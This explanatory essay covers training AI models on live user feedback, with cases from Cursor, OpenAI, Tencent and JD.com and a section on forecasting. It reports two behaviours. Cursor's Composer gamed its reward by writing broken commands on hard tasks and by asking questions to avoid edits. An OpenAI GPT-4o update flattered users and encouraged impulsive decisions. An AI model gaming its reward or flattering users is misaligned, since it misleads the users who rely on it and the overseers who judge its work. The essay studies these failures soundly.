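Tab's traffic makes this practical. Telling a 2% success rate from a 2.1% one takes about 627,000 cases, and Tab receives that many requests in a little over two minutes. Many requests lead to no suggestion, so users have nothing to react to, but even if only one request in a hundred drew a reaction, collecting enough cases would take less than four hours.

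### Retraining a coding agent every five hours

Cursor's second model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code under a user's direction. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks that it hasn't become worse on a set of tests and releases it. The company can repeat this as often as every five hours.

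It does so partly because the reward is noisy and each update needs a large batch. Training on old data could also push a behaviour past the point where it helps, according to Jackson and colleagues. Suppose the model rarely asks questions, and users respond well when it does. Training repeatedly on that log would make the model ask more and more, and only new data would show that constant questions annoy people. Facebook had a similar experience with a program that decides which notifications to send. In the live test, it began no better than the old system and improved as more of its training data came from its own decisions.

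In live tests on Composer 1.5, users kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor published no sample sizes or confidence intervals. But if users had kept 80% of edits before and the 2.28% is a relative gain, about 7,700 independent edits per group would be enough to detect it, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether the gain means better software, because users may keep an edit with an unnoticed bug that causes trouble months later.

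### How Composer cheated

Training on live reactions gave Composer opportunities to raise its reward without doing better work. Jackson and colleagues describe two.

Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid command, and the model learned to write broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Valid attempts at difficult tasks often earned a negative reward, which made them less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, everything else became more probable, including the broken commands, even though the discarded examples had no direct effect on training. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Analysts make a similar mistake when they compare messages using only stored conversations.

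The second trick was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because real users have work to finish and will complain. This is probably true when a command is broken, but users complain only if they notice a problem and dislike it, and some bad behaviour is pleasant to them.

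### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In a post on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

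User ratings are a useful signal, but training can favor flattery over honesty if it gives them too much weight. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.5 for the honest answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If training adds the ratings with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.90 to 0.78. The flattering answer scores higher at any weight above 0.5.

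OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. Its offline tests looked good, and the small group of users in a live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the numbers. A live test can't reveal a bad reward if it measures success by the same kind of user reaction that the reward is based on. Ratings from real users are still surrogates for later outcomes, since someone can give a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan before losing any money on it.

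### Feedback that contains the answer

Several companies now train models on users' corrections, which show what the right suggestion would have been, whereas a rejection shows only that the suggestion was wrong.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, did this with the code completion tool at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. Over 10,000 programmers used the tool each day and made an average of 273 requests each. The method works as follows:

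1. When the tool makes a suggestion, it notes the code before and after the gap it is trying to fill.
2. It follows the gap as the programmer types, whether or not they accepted the suggestion. When they move on or change the surrounding code, it saves whatever is now in the gap.
3. A larger language model cuts this text down to the piece the programmer needed at the moment of the request, and a further check removes faulty or unsafe code.
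4. The researchers train the tool to produce that piece directly.

They trained on 50,000 such examples, less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months of refining the method, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.0% with the old model and 37.6% with the new one. The tool's share of all code written inside the company rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. That is a 9% increase, compared with 39% for acceptance, so the tool was probably proposing less code, as Tab did. Changes in the users or the product could also have contributed to the five-month trend, but the similar gain outside the company makes it less likely that they explain all of it.

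In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from a shopping assistant on JD.com, a Chinese online shop. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

The first stage used 6,303 sessions that ended in a purchase. The model ranked the available products, and its reward depended on the position k at which it placed the product the customer had bought:

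$$r=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)}\quad\text{for }k\le 10$$

First place earns 1, second place 0.63, tenth place 0.29 and anything lower 0. The second stage used customers' next messages, such as "Only ones that can be delivered today." Another language model identified the complaint or new requirement in each message. The researchers gave this information to a copy of the shopping model, then trained the original, which did not have it, to choose each word with probabilities closer to the copy's. One customer remark could therefore adjust the probability of every word in the earlier reply.

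In 698 test sessions, the model put the purchased product first 26.8% of the time before training, 41.1% after the first stage and 42.1% after both stages. The share of problems its replies resolved, as judged by another language model, rose from 54.7% to 60.2%.

These are tests on old logs, and Zhang and colleagues report no live trial, so nobody knows whether customers would buy more with the new model. The first stage also leaves out every session without a purchase, so the model learns which products buyers chose but not which replies make people more likely to buy. Customers had seen the old assistant's recommendations before they chose, so the new model partly learns to copy those recommendations.

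One published example suggests that the judge was too generous. A customer wanted an outfit delivered the same day, and the old assistant had offered sets from two brands, marked for next-day delivery. The trained model recommended sets from the same two brands and said they qualified for express delivery. The judge counted the problem as resolved, although only the delivery would show whether the claim was true.

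### Questions that the world answers

Forecasting is a special case because, as in the work of Turtel and colleagues, one result can grade any number of forecasts. No propensity, overlap or importance weight is necessary. If the true probability of an event is q and the model says p, the expected squared error is

$$E[(p-y)^2]=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The second part is luck, and the model can't change it. The first part is smallest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting what it believes.

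Each outcome is still noisy. Suppose one forecaster says 60% and another says 70% for events whose true probability is 70%. The better forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.09, so detecting it with 80% power takes about 660 independent questions. The same questions can be used to score a hundred other forecasters, whereas a company comparing a hundred sales messages needs a new group of customers for each.

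Other researchers have also used events that had already resolved. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a system to forecast the answers to yes-or-no questions. They took 5,516 questions from forecasting sites and held back the later ones for testing. The system fell slightly short of the human forecasters' average. In 2025, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues had a language model write about 52,000 questions from news articles, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. They report that the trained model matched much larger commercial models on later events.

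The main danger is *leakage*, when the model gets information about the answer that it would not have had at the time. Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025) describe several ways this happens. The model may have read about the event during its original training. A web search restricted to older pages may return an article that someone has since updated. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a researcher in 2026 collects only questions that have already resolved, the list can include "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?" only if the company has already gone bankrupt. Chandak and colleagues avoided the search problem by using a fixed news archive.

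A large number of questions can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Two hundred questions about one election may all depend on the same swing in the vote, so a model that guessed that swing would look skilful on all of them. Testing the model on a later period helps, provided that period contains many unrelated events.

### Will scale make weak signals enough?

Dong and colleagues believe that learning from use will keep improving as data accumulates. When they increased their Python training set from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, the model's output became steadily more similar to what users had written, with a few exceptions and no sign of levelling off. They suggest that data from use may one day matter more than the published text that models first train on.

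Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Second Half* that the most important part of reinforcement learning may be the knowledge a model already has. An agent that has read millions of emails doesn't need sales figures to learn that insulting customers is a bad idea, so it only has to use a weak signal to choose among a few sensible options. Yao was explaining why language models had learned to reason and use computers, and did not claim that prior knowledge solves the problem of slow outcomes.

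These systems may instead have succeeded because their feedback is fast and frequent. Rawat says medicine and economic policy are missing partly because they lack such feedback and can't cheaply or safely experiment on live decisions. Composer usually gets its users' reactions within an hour, and Tab gets them almost at once.

Prior knowledge reduces the number of options an agent has to try, because the agent can rule out bad messages without testing them. But the agent needs just as many customers to tell apart two sensible messages with similar sales rates.

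Prior knowledge also helps least with surprising feedback, a problem that Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) call the "Signal-or-Noise Dilemma" in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*. Their method has the model predict what users will want changed, then compares the prediction with what the users said. Suppose half of all feedback is noise, and useful feedback is nine times as likely as noise to match the prediction. Then only 10% of the matching feedback is noise. But if useful feedback and noise are equally likely to be far from the prediction, half of the surprising feedback is noise, and the model can't tell which half. Surprising feedback is also where the model has the most to learn. The method therefore trains the model directly only on feedback close to its predictions, and uses the rest to train a critic that suggests revisions.

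The evidence for scale is also narrower than the claim. Dong and colleagues measured the effect of more data offline, on one programming language, with examples that each contained a correct answer. They acknowledge that their feedback arrives within minutes or hours, and that in projects lasting days or weeks it would be hard to tell which suggestion contributed to the result. Forecasting is the best evidence for scale because training on its outcomes works even though they are noisy and sometimes slow. But each forecasting outcome can be used to score every possible answer, unlike the outcome of a sales call.

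The current evidence therefore fits the second reading better, but it doesn't show that slow outcomes are useless. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work alone for hours at a time, so that users respond less often but judge finished work. They think this feedback will be clearer, and are adapting their training to it. None of these companies has published a randomized comparison between an agent trained on results that arrive weeks later and one trained on same-day reactions.
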